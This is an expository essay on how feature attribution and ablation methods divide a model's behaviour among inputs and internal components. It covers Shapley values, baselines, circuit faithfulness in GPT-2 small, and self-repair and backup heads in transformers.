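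Efficiency is also a choice. We could instead require that when two features merge into one, the new feature's share equals the sum of their old shares. Only the Banzhaf value satisfies this requirement together with linearity, the dummy axiom, anonymity and the ban on negative shares mentioned above. It averages a feature's contribution over all sets of the other features, weighting each set equally. For f = x₁x₂x₃, moving from all zeros to all ones, the Shapley value gives each feature a third and the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter, so the Banzhaf shares add up to only three quarters of the total. But if we treat x₁ and x₂ as a single feature, their joint Shapley value falls from two thirds to a half, while their joint Banzhaf value stays at a half. Efficiency and the merging requirement both seem reasonable, but no rule can satisfy both along with the other axioms.

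A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the shares. This is useful because researchers can then argue about principles instead of formulas, and those who adopt the same principles can compare their results. But the theorem doesn't make the shares facts about the model. Someone who prefers shares of 2 and 4 can agree with someone who prefers 3.5 and 2.5 about the model's output for every possible input.

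### A common form for many methods

Gevaert and Saeys show that a wide range of attribution methods, including some not designed with game theory in mind, depend on three choices. Researchers choose which aspect of the model's behaviour to explain, such as its output or its error; how to remove features, for example by setting them to a baseline; and how to combine the results of removing different sets of features into a number for each feature.

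The removal rule splits the model into parts, one for each set of features. The part for a set S is the output with only the features in S present, minus the parts for all the smaller sets within S. In the first example, with a baseline of zero, the parts are 2x₁, x₂ and 3x₁x₂. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every way of writing a model as a sum of such parts comes from some removal rule. Much of the disagreement between methods then comes from how they use the same parts.

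| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature alone to the baseline | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Remove each feature alone from the input | 5 | 4 | – | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | – | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor index for pairs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

When two features interact, adding each one on its own leaves out the interaction, and removing each one on its own counts it twice. Instead of dividing the interaction between the two features, the Shapley-Taylor index reports it as a separate amount for the pair, as Kamath and colleagues did for queries and keys. An index that stops at pairs still divides any interaction among three or more features.

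Which features interact is a fact about the model and does not depend on these choices, although the credit each feature gets for the interaction does. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every function has a unique smallest collection of interactions that any decomposition must include. In their example, x₁ + x₂x₃, x₂ interacts with x₃, and x₁ acts alone. The function can also be written as 2x₁ + (x₂x₃ − x₁), which makes x₁ appear to interact with the other two features, but that interaction is not in the smallest collection. Similarly, changing the baseline in the first example changes the size of each part, but no baseline makes the joint part disappear for every input.

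### When the shares answer a different question

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have helped. It is natural to take a positive attribution for income as a yes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a guess if the method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. (They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone.)

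A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its actual value 1. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, then keeps rising. Another model's output also starts at 0, but rises to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1 at the actual value and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, because each model's output is 1 higher at the actual value than at the baseline. But increasing the feature further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

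The features in this example don't interact and there is no order to choose, so every complete method gives the same answer. Once the baseline is fixed, nothing about the attribution is conventional, but the applicant still can't tell from it what to do.

The general theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour within that range with simple bends outside it. Neural networks satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, for any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, there are two models that each show a different one of these behaviours but have the same attribution. Therefore, no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its rate of false alarms.

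This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature, and which direction to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as taking the gradient there, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

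Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. For example, one can test whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis by changing the watermark's pixels and seeing whether the output changes. This tests the effect directly but can take many runs. They calculate that, for ten pixels and models whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. They contrast this approach with a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results. The earlier example in which both features had a share of zero shows why that doesn't follow.

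### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Attributions can also change even when the attribution method stays the same. Training usually involves some randomness, which programmers control with a number called a seed. For *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values. The models were collections of decision trees, not neural networks. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features that more than 10% of the models ranked in the less common order. Of the 43 datasets with 20 or more features, 93% had such a pair.

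In a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also trained small neural networks on this dataset, and 87% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 37% for the decision trees. When they kept one network and repeated only the estimation of SHAP values, 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks rather than estimation errors. Correlation alone does not cause flips. In a loan dataset, three pairs of features were correlated but clearly differed in importance, and their order never became unstable.

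Caraker and colleagues prove that if training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking method can match every model, give the same ranking for all of them and rank every pair of features. If income ranks above debt in one model and below it in another, a single ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the pair unranked.

These flips, like the earlier differences between networks, are differences between models, not different ways of dividing one model's output. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Training with one seed might produce f = x₁, and training with another might produce f = x₂. The two models make identical predictions on the data, but changing x₁ alone affects only the first. The Shapley value gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and all of it to x₂ in the second, and both attributions are correct.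 Caraker and colleagues likewise say that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

The instability can still matter a great deal to the people affected. In a simulation of loan decisions with 25 models, the main reason given for rejection depended on which model the lender used for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of many models, so that interchangeable features receive roughly equal values. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which may be what a scientist wants to know, but a rejected applicant has more reason to ask about the model the lender used. Averaging also doesn't settle how to split an interaction between features. If every seed produced 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, the average shares of x₁ and x₂ would be 3.5 and 2.5 under the Shapley value, but 2 and 4 under a rule that always changes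 x₁ first.

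## Choosing what a cause is compared with

Even in a model with no interactions, the choice of baseline can change which feature contributes most. For the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1,1), a baseline of (0,0) gives a total effect of 3, of which x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1. A baseline of (0.8, 0) gives a total effect of 1.4, of which x₁ contributes 0.4 and x₂ contributes 1. The Shapley value and integrated gradients agree on the contributions for each baseline, because there is no interaction to split between the features.

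Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income and payment history. An applicant's higher score may be due mostly to income when compared with someone who has neither, but mostly to payment history when compared with someone who earns nearly as much and has never borrowed.

### Fixed, marginal and conditional baselines

To calculate Shapley values, researchers need to know what a model would predict without some of its features, but most models can't run with features missing. There are three common ways to supply the missing values. A *fixed* baseline takes them from one reference input, such as an average applicant. A *marginal* baseline takes them from many people in the data, one person at a time, and averages the resulting predictions. A *conditional* baseline averages the predictions for people in the data who match the applicant whose prediction is being explained on the features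 that are present.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, f = x₁. The applicant has a high income (x₁ = 1) and lives in a wealthy district (x₂ = 1). In the lender's data, half the people have both and the other half have neither.

| Baseline | Total effect | Income | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the conditional baseline, learning the value of either feature first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 0.25, even though the model never uses the district.

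Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that researchers were using many variants of the Shapley value and getting very different results. They argue that this makes the Shapley value's uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason to trust any one variant. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what the model predicts for each set of features, and each kind of baseline gives different predictions. They tested this with a linear model trained on real data to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model used only three of the measurements, but with the conditional baseline the other seven also received credit.

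Conditional baselines also have a problem with measurements that rarely repeat exactly. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, learning any one feature identifies the patient, and all the features get equal shares whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the shares then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

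Even a marginal baseline is ambiguous. For f = x₁x₂ and the lender's data, drawing both missing values from the same person gives each feature an attribution of 0.25. Drawing them from different people raises this to 0.375, because some of the reference people then combine a high income with a poor district, or the reverse.

Sundararajan and Najmi favour a fixed baseline and prove their own uniqueness theorem for it. That theorem also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't determine which one to use. They suggest choosing a baseline that suits the purpose of the explanation. For example, an explanation for a rejected applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change get credit.

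Whether it is a mistake to credit an unused feature depends on the question. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone checking a model for fairness would wrongly conclude that it uses a protected feature. But Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, consider the ability to credit unused features an advantage. They studied COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its developers did not train it on race, but race can still matter through its association with features it does use. In the lender's case, the fixed baseline reflects the fact that changing the district would not change the prediction, and the conditional baseline reflects the fact that knowing the district would help someone guess it.

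### Inputs that could not exist

Mase and colleagues object to fixed and marginal baselines because they mix features from different people. The result can be someone who graduated from high school before being born, or a patient whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. The model's predictions for such inputs are unreliable because its training data contained nothing like them.

Mase and colleagues give the example of the function f = x₁x₂(1 − x₃), for a population in which the combination (1,1,0) is impossible. The output is then 0 for everyone who could exist. But if we move from a baseline of (1,1,1) to an input of (0,0,0), the Shapley value gives 1/3 to x₃ and −1/6 to each of the others, because x₃ changes first in a third of the possible orders, and this produces the impossible combination. Dishonest developers could exploit this. Mase and colleagues cite an experiment in which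 an algorithm that treated real people unfairly was rated fair because it behaved differently on mixed inputs.

Their alternative, cohort Shapley, uses only real observations. It averages the predictions for people similar to the applicant on a given set of features, so it resembles a conditional baseline that accepts near matches. The user has to decide what counts as similar. They don't expect a "bakeoff" between algorithms to show which definition of importance is right, because there are no known true attributions for the algorithms to estimate.

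### How much disagreement comes from baselines

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) starts from interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another. Nearly all of them thought that the numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

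Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank. Practitioners shown conflicting explanations relied on arbitrary rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do in 86% of their responses.

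On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each input, so for f = 2x₁ + x₂ it is always 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The second pair measures each input's contribution relative to a baseline. With a baseline of zero, the contributions at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1 are 0.4 and 1.

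*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises one for one with a feature whose average is 2. When the feature is at its average, its share is about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with a baseline of the average. In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts a feature's shares by the same amount for everyone. The shares from two methods can therefore rise and fall together across people while the methods rank each person's features differently. Koenen and Wright found this pattern in the COMPAS data for the methods that don't rely on plain gradients.

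Their larger simulations also support the argument, but those simulations had no interactions or correlated features. Disagreement therefore couldn't come from interactions or from the choice between marginal and conditional baselines, which coincide when features are independent. Baselines clearly explain some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured, but the simulations can't show that baselines explain most of it in real data.

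The choice of outcome also matters. A lender's model might output log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of repayment), a probability, or a decision to accept or reject. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the sign of a feature's share and the choice of top feature can differ between these three outputs. Suppose two independent features add up to give the log-odds, and the average applicant is more likely than not to repay. For an applicant who is average in both features, each feature's share of the log-odds is zero, but its share of the probability is positive. This is because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens near the top, which makes the average probability across applicants lower than the average applicant's probability.

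### What to put in place of a component

Ablation requires a similar choice, because researchers have to put some value in place of a component's output. Suppose an attention head writes 10 on half of a set of prompts and 12 on the other half, and the output score rises one for one with it. On a prompt where the head writes 12, there are several possible replacements:

- *Zero ablation* lowers the score by 12. It measures what the head's whole output contributes.
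- *Mean ablation* replaces 12 with 11, the average over the prompts, and lowers the score by 1. It measures what is special about the head's output on this prompt.
- *Resample ablation* takes the head's value from another prompt and lowers the score by 0 or 2. If the other prompt differs in only one detail, such as a name, this measures what that detail contributes through the head.

Mean and resample ablation remove the part of an attention head's output that varies across the prompts and keep the part that is constant. Zero ablation removes both, but the head may never output zero, so some of the damage may come from the network's response to an unfamiliar state.

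Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and it can also pass false or inconsistent information to the rest of the network, which they call spoofing. Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component's output with whichever constant least harms average performance on the task. This measures how well the model could have done without any information from the component.

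Suppose a head writes −1 or 1 equally often, and a later layer squares the result. The output is always 1, whichever value the head writes. Mean ablation replaces the value with 0, which changes the output to 0 and makes the head appear important. Optimal ablation replaces it with 1 or −1, which leaves the output unchanged. Optimal ablation never does more damage than zero, mean or random resample ablation, because each of these uses either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do better on average than the best constant in it.

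Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that end just before a name. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing. This is a good reason to prefer optimal ablation for measuring how much information a component provides. But if an attention head outputs 10 on every prompt, optimal ablation replaces 10 with 10, so the head's measured importance is zero even if the network would fail without it.

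### Circuit scores under different ablations

Researchers also use ablation to test a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. A well-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The paper that identified this circuit reports that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

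In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. The original researchers had used mean ablation on whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead gave much higher scores, some of them above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a bigger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some versions of the test gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit put the wrong name ahead. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave higher scores than averaging before calculating the percentage.

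Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that programmers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position in a text, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The network uses one of its connections only for information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that resampling requires, all three could recover it perfectly.

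One paper concludes that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Suppose a model completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers test a circuit by replacing the outputs of the components outside it. Zero ablation, which replaces those outputs with zeros, is appropriate if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides that a name comes next. Mean ablation replaces them with their averages over similar prompts, and is appropriate if the circuit only has to choose the right name, because the averages can preserve the information that a name comes next.

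More recent work has found similar sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identified circuits for a code documentation task by swapping in activations from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that one model did well when researchers kept one group of heads and zeroed all the others, although removing that group did relatively little harm. One possible explanation is that the zeroed heads had been interfering with the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits with mean ablation and acknowledges that a stricter test based on resampling was much harder to pass.

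### What stating the contrast settles

One reply is that a baseline is part of the question, like the stated alternative in Northcott's definition of causal strength. On this view, someone who reports shares of 2 and 1 for f = 2x₁ + x₂ doesn't disagree with someone who reports 0.4 and 1, and either could check the other's figures by running the model. Nor do the circuit's scores in GPT-2 small conflict, since the 87% and the score above 100% come from different tests.

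This reply is correct, so much of the variation between baselines is not conventional. But a stated baseline doesn't determine how to split an interaction. A phrase such as "compared with the average applicant" can also be too vague to count as a stated baseline, since it might mean one applicant with average features or an average over many applicants' predictions.

The reply is also little help when nobody states the contrast. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed often checked whether salary was more important than credit score in loan approvals. Without a contrast, that question is incomplete, and no experiment on the model can answer it. The context sometimes supplies the contrast, as when a rejected applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. But whoever produces the explanation may choose a contrast that suits them. If a lender compares an applicant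 with a baseline of the same age, the share attributed to age is zero even if the model penalises older applicants heavily. The figure is accurate, but an applicant who doesn't know the baseline could take it to mean that age played no part.

A claim is safer if it holds for a wide range of baselines. In the model f = 2x₁ + x₂, if the baseline for x₂ is 0, x₁ ranks first whenever its own baseline is below 0.5. Researchers can similarly repeat an ablation with several replacements to test whether the same circuit is right for each. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports such a test for fixed sets of attention heads.

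Sometimes the choice of replacement makes little difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model follow examples in which every sum is one too high. The model stopped adding the extra one and gave the ordinary sum whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zero, the mean or a value specific to each prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared zero and mean ablation on circuits of heads and MLPs in five models. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the paper's main conclusions held under both.

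In other cases it is harder to tell whether a result holds when the comparison changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying text from prompts made of rarer or more common tokens. They tested whether the connections found only for one frequency range were specialised for it. Under resample ablation, these connections improved accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more in their own range than in the others. Under zero ablation the advantage almost vanished, and under mean ablation it was not statistically significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to the resampling. But zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling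 but less certain. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

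## Dividing behaviour among internal components

The output score of a transformer looks like an effect that can be divided in only one way. The final residual stream is the sum of the vectors that the heads and MLPs wrote and the one the network started with. The network divides this sum by a measure of its size, σ, and combines the result with a fixed set of weights, w, to get the score for a given next token. If cᵢ is the vector that component i wrote, then, apart from any constant,

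score = w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / σ = w · c₁/σ + w · c₂/σ + … + w · cₙ/σ

Each term on the right is one component's direct logit attribution. The terms add up to the score, with no need to choose an order or split an interaction, provided that σ is fixed at its value on the prompt, as it is in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). If σ is free to change, the components interact through it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) removes layer normalisation from models as large as GPT-2 XL. The sum is then exact without holding anything fixed, but it describes the altered model.

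This sum doesn't credit a component for its effects through later components. Suppose an early head, A, adds 0.5 to the score directly. A later head, B, would add 1 without A, but it also reads A's output and adds another 2 in response. Direct logit attribution assigns 0.5 to A and 3 to B, which correctly adds up to 3.5. But if an experimenter replaces A's output with zero, the score falls by 2.5, five times A's attribution. The late heads in Gemma that changed the output despite having no direct attribution were an extreme case of this.

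### Direct and indirect effects

In causal inference terms, A has a total effect of 2.5, with a direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of 2 through B. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the network adds A's vector to B's. They may not add up if a later layer multiplies the two vectors, as an attention head does when one affects its attention weight and the other affects its value.

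Let a be what an early head writes and m what a middle component writes in response, and suppose that the outcome is

Y = a + m + 2am, where m = a

If a goes from 0 to 1, m follows and Y rises from 0 to 4. "Direct" now means by any route that bypasses m. If we hold m at 0 while a rises, Y goes up by 1, and then letting m rise adds 3, so the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 3. If we instead let m rise first, while the routes that bypass it still carry the old value of a, Y goes up by 1, and then updating those routes adds 3, so the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 1. The two splits differ because the interaction of 2 is counted as part of the effect of whichever route changes last.

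McGrath and colleagues define the direct and indirect effects by changing one route and keeping the other at its starting value. Under these definitions, raising a from 0 to 1 has direct and indirect effects of 1 and 1, which add up to less than the total effect. Ablating a, which takes it from 1 back to 0, produces losses of 3 and 3, which add up to more than the total. Neither pair divides the total effect between the two routes, although each figure correctly describes one experiment.

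Researchers can run all of these experiments on a network. In *activation patching*, they run the model on a second prompt, store a head's output, and insert it while the model processes the first prompt. The later layers recompute from the inserted output, so this measures the head's total effect. *Path patching* inserts the stored output only into what a chosen later component reads, and leaves everything else the head feeds into unchanged. In the example, path patching gives a direct effect of 1 if the experimenter starts with *a* at 0 and switches the direct route on, and 3 if the experimenter starts with *a* at 1 and switches that route off. A report of a head's direct effect therefore needs to state which starting point the experimenter used.

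The two kinds of patching can also show how a signal travels. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares them on heads that retrieve information from earlier in a text. When the researchers fully ablated these retrieval heads, certain later heads contributed more to the score, as if acting as backups. When they removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backups, the backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the loss of that input cannot by itself explain the increase. However, cutting the direct input to heads that suppress a token the model already favours was enough to make them suppress it less.

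### Crediting the sender or the receiver

In the example with two heads, A's signal causes B to add 2 to the score. Direct logit attribution credits the 2 to B, which wrote it. Someone interested in what started the process would credit A. Biologists face the same choice between neighbour-modulated fitness, which counts extra offspring for the individual that has them, and inclusive fitness, which counts them for the helper. In both fields, either account gives the right total if it is used consistently.

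| Rule | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the receiver | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Credit the sender | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Choosing between sender and receiver amounts to choosing the order in which the heads are restored. If both heads start out ablated and we restore A first, A adds 0.5 and B then adds 3. If we restore B first, B adds 1 and A then adds 2.5. The 2 that passes from one head to the other is an interaction, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

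An experimenter who ablates each head in turn and reports the damage mixes the two accounts. Removing A does 2.5 units of damage and removing B does 3, which adds up to 5.5 because the 2 units that depend on both heads are counted twice. When biologists calculate an individual's inclusive fitness, they avoid this mistake by excluding any offspring it has because of others' help.

Crediting the sender also leaves it unclear where to stop. B responded to A, but A responded to something earlier, and so on back to the words of the prompt. If the effect to be divided is the difference between two prompts, crediting the original sender gives everything to the words that differ and nothing to any component, since no component would have changed without them. Researchers who stop at head A are choosing to treat it as the starting point. Crediting the receiver has the opposite bias, towards components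 near the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the score, while the last layers had only direct effects. A researcher could therefore locate a behaviour early or late in the same network, depending on whether they measured total or direct effects.

### Redundant heads

Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, which scores 1. Removing one head leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. The Shapley value averages what each head adds over the two orders in which they can be restored. The head restored first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a half.

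Each head's Shapley value would also be a half if the heads could only produce the answer together, in which case removing either one would destroy the behaviour. The shares therefore don't show whether the model can still produce the answer without one of the heads, but a single ablation would.

Two heads can have equal Shapley values even when only one of them produced the answer. In one network, heads A and B might each write the answer regardless of the other, with a later layer capping the total at 1. In another, B might write it only when A is missing. Every combination of ablations gives the same result in both networks, so their Shapley values are the same. But researchers can see from the activations that A wrote the whole answer on this prompt in the second network. Two attributions can therefore fit every ablation result without describing what happened equally well.

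*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies redundancy in the GPT-2 small circuit for completing sentences with the right name. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name to the output. The right name's score normally exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57, and ablating all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight other heads that compensate. Ablating all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

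Such backups are hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if researchers test heads one at a time in an otherwise intact model. They therefore ablate the three main heads first and then check which of the remaining heads has become more important. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interactions that link it to the ablated set. For instance, if two heads are redundant, the effect of removing one rises from 0 to 1 once the other is gone, so the interaction between them is 1.

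Ranking heads by this growth in importance placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating different sets of three heads instead, with similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than chance, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disturbance. It shows that the backups matter and what they back up, but it doesn't assign each head a share of the behaviour.

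### Self-repair

Ablating a component can do less damage than its direct attribution would suggest. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Redundancy is one of several causes, and not all of them involve a backup component.

McGrath and colleagues studied how a language model compensates for the loss of a layer, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a named person played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, this lowered the score of the model's preferred token by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They had expected a drop at least that large, because the replacement might disrupt later layers too. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one's output was replaced.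 Late MLPs, which had been lowering the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer's output was replaced, and there they restored about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues asked which component is responsible for the output, the layer active in the intact network or the layers that compensate when it is lost. This combines two questions, each with a clear answer. The layer active in the intact network produced its part of the score on the actual run, and the other layers would have produced most of that part if it had failed.

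*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. It measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the score minus the actual fall in the score when the head was ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

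Some of this repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller σ, which scales up the contributions of everything that remains. Suppose the score is 20, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor raises everything else by 2%. The new score is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89. Ablating the head has lowered the score by 0.11 instead of 0.5, even though no other component behaved differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough.

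Another cause of self-repair is called erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score, and a later component reads this and subtracts 0.7. If we ablate the first, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda say that self-repair makes it unclear what a component's "true effect" is, but in this example we know the whole mechanism. The first component contributes 1 if we attribute the subtraction to the second component, and 0.3 if we attribute it to the first. No further experiment could show that one of these is the true figure.

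They also point out that someone looking for a circuit only has to decide which components are important, not exactly how important they are. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which components are chosen. This is a good defence of many circuit studies, but it fails where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the three heads in GPT-2 small.

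### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the explanation is close to erasure. On their account, the components that seem to compensate for the ablated component were already opposing it, and ablation merely stops it from offsetting their effect. They call these components counterweights.

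An ordinary ablation cannot test this idea because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal gradually instead. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the answer. They then weakened and reversed the signal in those neurons while measuring the contributions of 81 later units. A backup should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change steadily from the start.

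The contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

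In the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the later units' response. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. The studies also used different tasks and kinds of intervention.

Whether a head is a dormant backup or an active counterweight is a question of fact that experiments like these can answer, and the answer may vary between heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more and more, while the suppression of favoured tokens almost disappeared. The evidence for straight-line responses comes mainly from true-or-false answers, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the lines flattened when they pushed the signal beyond its natural range.

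### Shapley values for components

Single ablations miss redundancy, so one remedy is to average over many combinations of components. Zhang and colleagues list one method that applies the Shapley value to components, Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020. Calculating exact values is infeasible for most networks. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can be ablated in about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling or with gradients. For example, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) approximates Shapley values for the neurons in a layer by averaging gradients over many altered inputs.

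Such shortcuts work better on some tasks than others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores methods by how well the heads and MLPs they rate highest reproduce a behaviour. On four subject-verb agreement tests, multiplying a single gradient by the activation did almost as well as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, this shortcut scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. The shortcut probably did worse on arithmetic because it treats a large change as one tiny step, the error described earlier.

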